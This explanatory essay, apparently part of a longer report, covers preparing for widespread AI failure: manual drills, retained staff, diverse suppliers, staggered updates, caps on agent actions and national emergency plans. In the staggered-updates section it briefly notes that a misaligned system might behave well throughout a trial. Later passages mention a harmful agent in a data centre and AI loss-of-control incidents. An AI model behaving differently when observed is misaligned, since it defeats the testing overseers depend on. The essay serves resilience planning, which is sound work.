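Adaptation succeeds if people can hold out longer than it takes to rebuild what they have lost. Suppose the dispatchers in the example can work 60-hour weeks for six weeks before too many fall ill or resign, and the centre needs six months to hire and train more. Borrowed dispatchers could cover the remaining four and a half months. Without them, the centre has to postpone more calls, train people faster or get its AI back.

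People may cope better than such figures suggest, as Maersk's staff did when they worked by hand and children's doctors did when they treated adults in 2020. But both groups were adapting skills they used every day. Staff who have only ever supervised an AI would have fewer skills to adapt, and Maersk's rebuilding took about ten days, not six months.

If every AI system failed suddenly, organizations might have only days or weeks to adapt, but they could have years beforehand to prepare. Preparing is easier now than it will be later, because most companies in the Deloitte survey were not yet using agents heavily and many of their staff still remember how they worked before.

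### Manual drills and retained staff

Drills are the cheapest preparation. If practice cuts the time for a paper call from twelve minutes to nine, the dispatch centre needs one extra dispatcher instead of two, and its own staff can cover that work with 52-hour weeks. The break-even share rises from 20% to 33%, so aid lasts longer if only some regions fail. A one-hour drill would teach staff to switch to paper, but it wouldn't show how tired they would be in the second week or whether the paper forms would run out.

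One official told Connor and colleagues that a busy department finds it hard to take on another large project. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual modes or older systems that can run without AI, even though they cost money to maintain. He warns that if an operator redesigns a system so that it cannot run without AI, a failure will be extremely difficult to deal with.

Keeping enough staff for a complete manual fallback is expensive. Two more dispatchers on every shift would mean hiring eight or nine people in addition to the thirteen and raise the wage bill by about two-thirds. Few organisations would pay that, especially if they bought the AI to save on wages. A register of retired dispatchers, who may be the only people who remember the cards, would be much cheaper. It would need renewing, though, because in twenty years retired dispatchers will be people who always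 worked with software.

### Varied suppliers and staggered updates

From the 1960s to the 1980s, according to prue, the US Department of Defense required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component. prue proposes requiring similar variety in the AI and chips that governments buy, with the strictest rules for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure. Such rules would protect better against outages than against shared mistakes.

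*AI as Normal Technology* supports greater variety through more competition and openly released models because these increase resilience, but concedes that they might make a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) harder to control. It recommends pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

Staggered updates are easier to agree on. A company sends an update to a small share of customers, waits, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to only 1% of the machines that crashed, and had waited until it found the fault, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% would have kept working and could have helped with the recovery, much as regions outside a storm's path can help those it hits.

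A trial period does little against faults that take longer than that to appear. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a model that gives slightly worse medical advice might reach every customer before anyone notices. A misaligned system might also behave well throughout the trial. Urgent security fixes often cannot wait for one, because attackers may already be using the weakness.

Users can also limit the damage an agent does. Jackson suggests capping how many actions it can take in an hour, giving it access only to what it needs, and planning how to disconnect from other companies' systems. If the agent in the earlier example needed a person's approval to place more than 100 orders an hour, and a fault made it try to order thousands of parts, it would have to stop after the first 100 orders and wait for approval.

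Some companies may not prepare, because a careless supplier could still cause them to fail. Jackson notes that researchers raised the same worry about protection against terrorism after 2001. He offers a commercial reason to prepare anyway. In his hypothetical example, a company or country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival, but loses 5% less to accidents, eventually overtakes it. However, a company that expects to be overtaken next year may not be able to wait.

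### National plans for AI emergencies

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents. But The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that reporting an incident is different from responding to it, and that no American federal plan covers what to do when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), also calls for comprehensive response protocols.

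Planners have to decide what counts as an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* sets the minimum for a catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The NotPetya cyberattack, which did $10 billion in damage, would have qualified if an AI had caused it. A plan based on this threshold would therefore need to cover failures much less severe than an AI takeover.

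Firefighters have the legal authority to cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson doubts that officials have such clear authority over a data centre suspected of running a harmful agent. Officials who had to negotiate with its owner, its other customers and a neighbouring state could lose hours while the damage spread. Even with clear authority, they would need to know which machines to disconnect, and they could not work that out in time unless the operator had prepared for it.

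A plan for a worldwide failure would also have to assume that other states and the usual contractors could not help. Officials would need to decide beforehand which services would get the remaining computers and trained staff, and which would stop. They would also need a way to communicate those decisions without the failed AI. An exercise could test the plan by telling every participating agency that its neighbours had lost the same systems.
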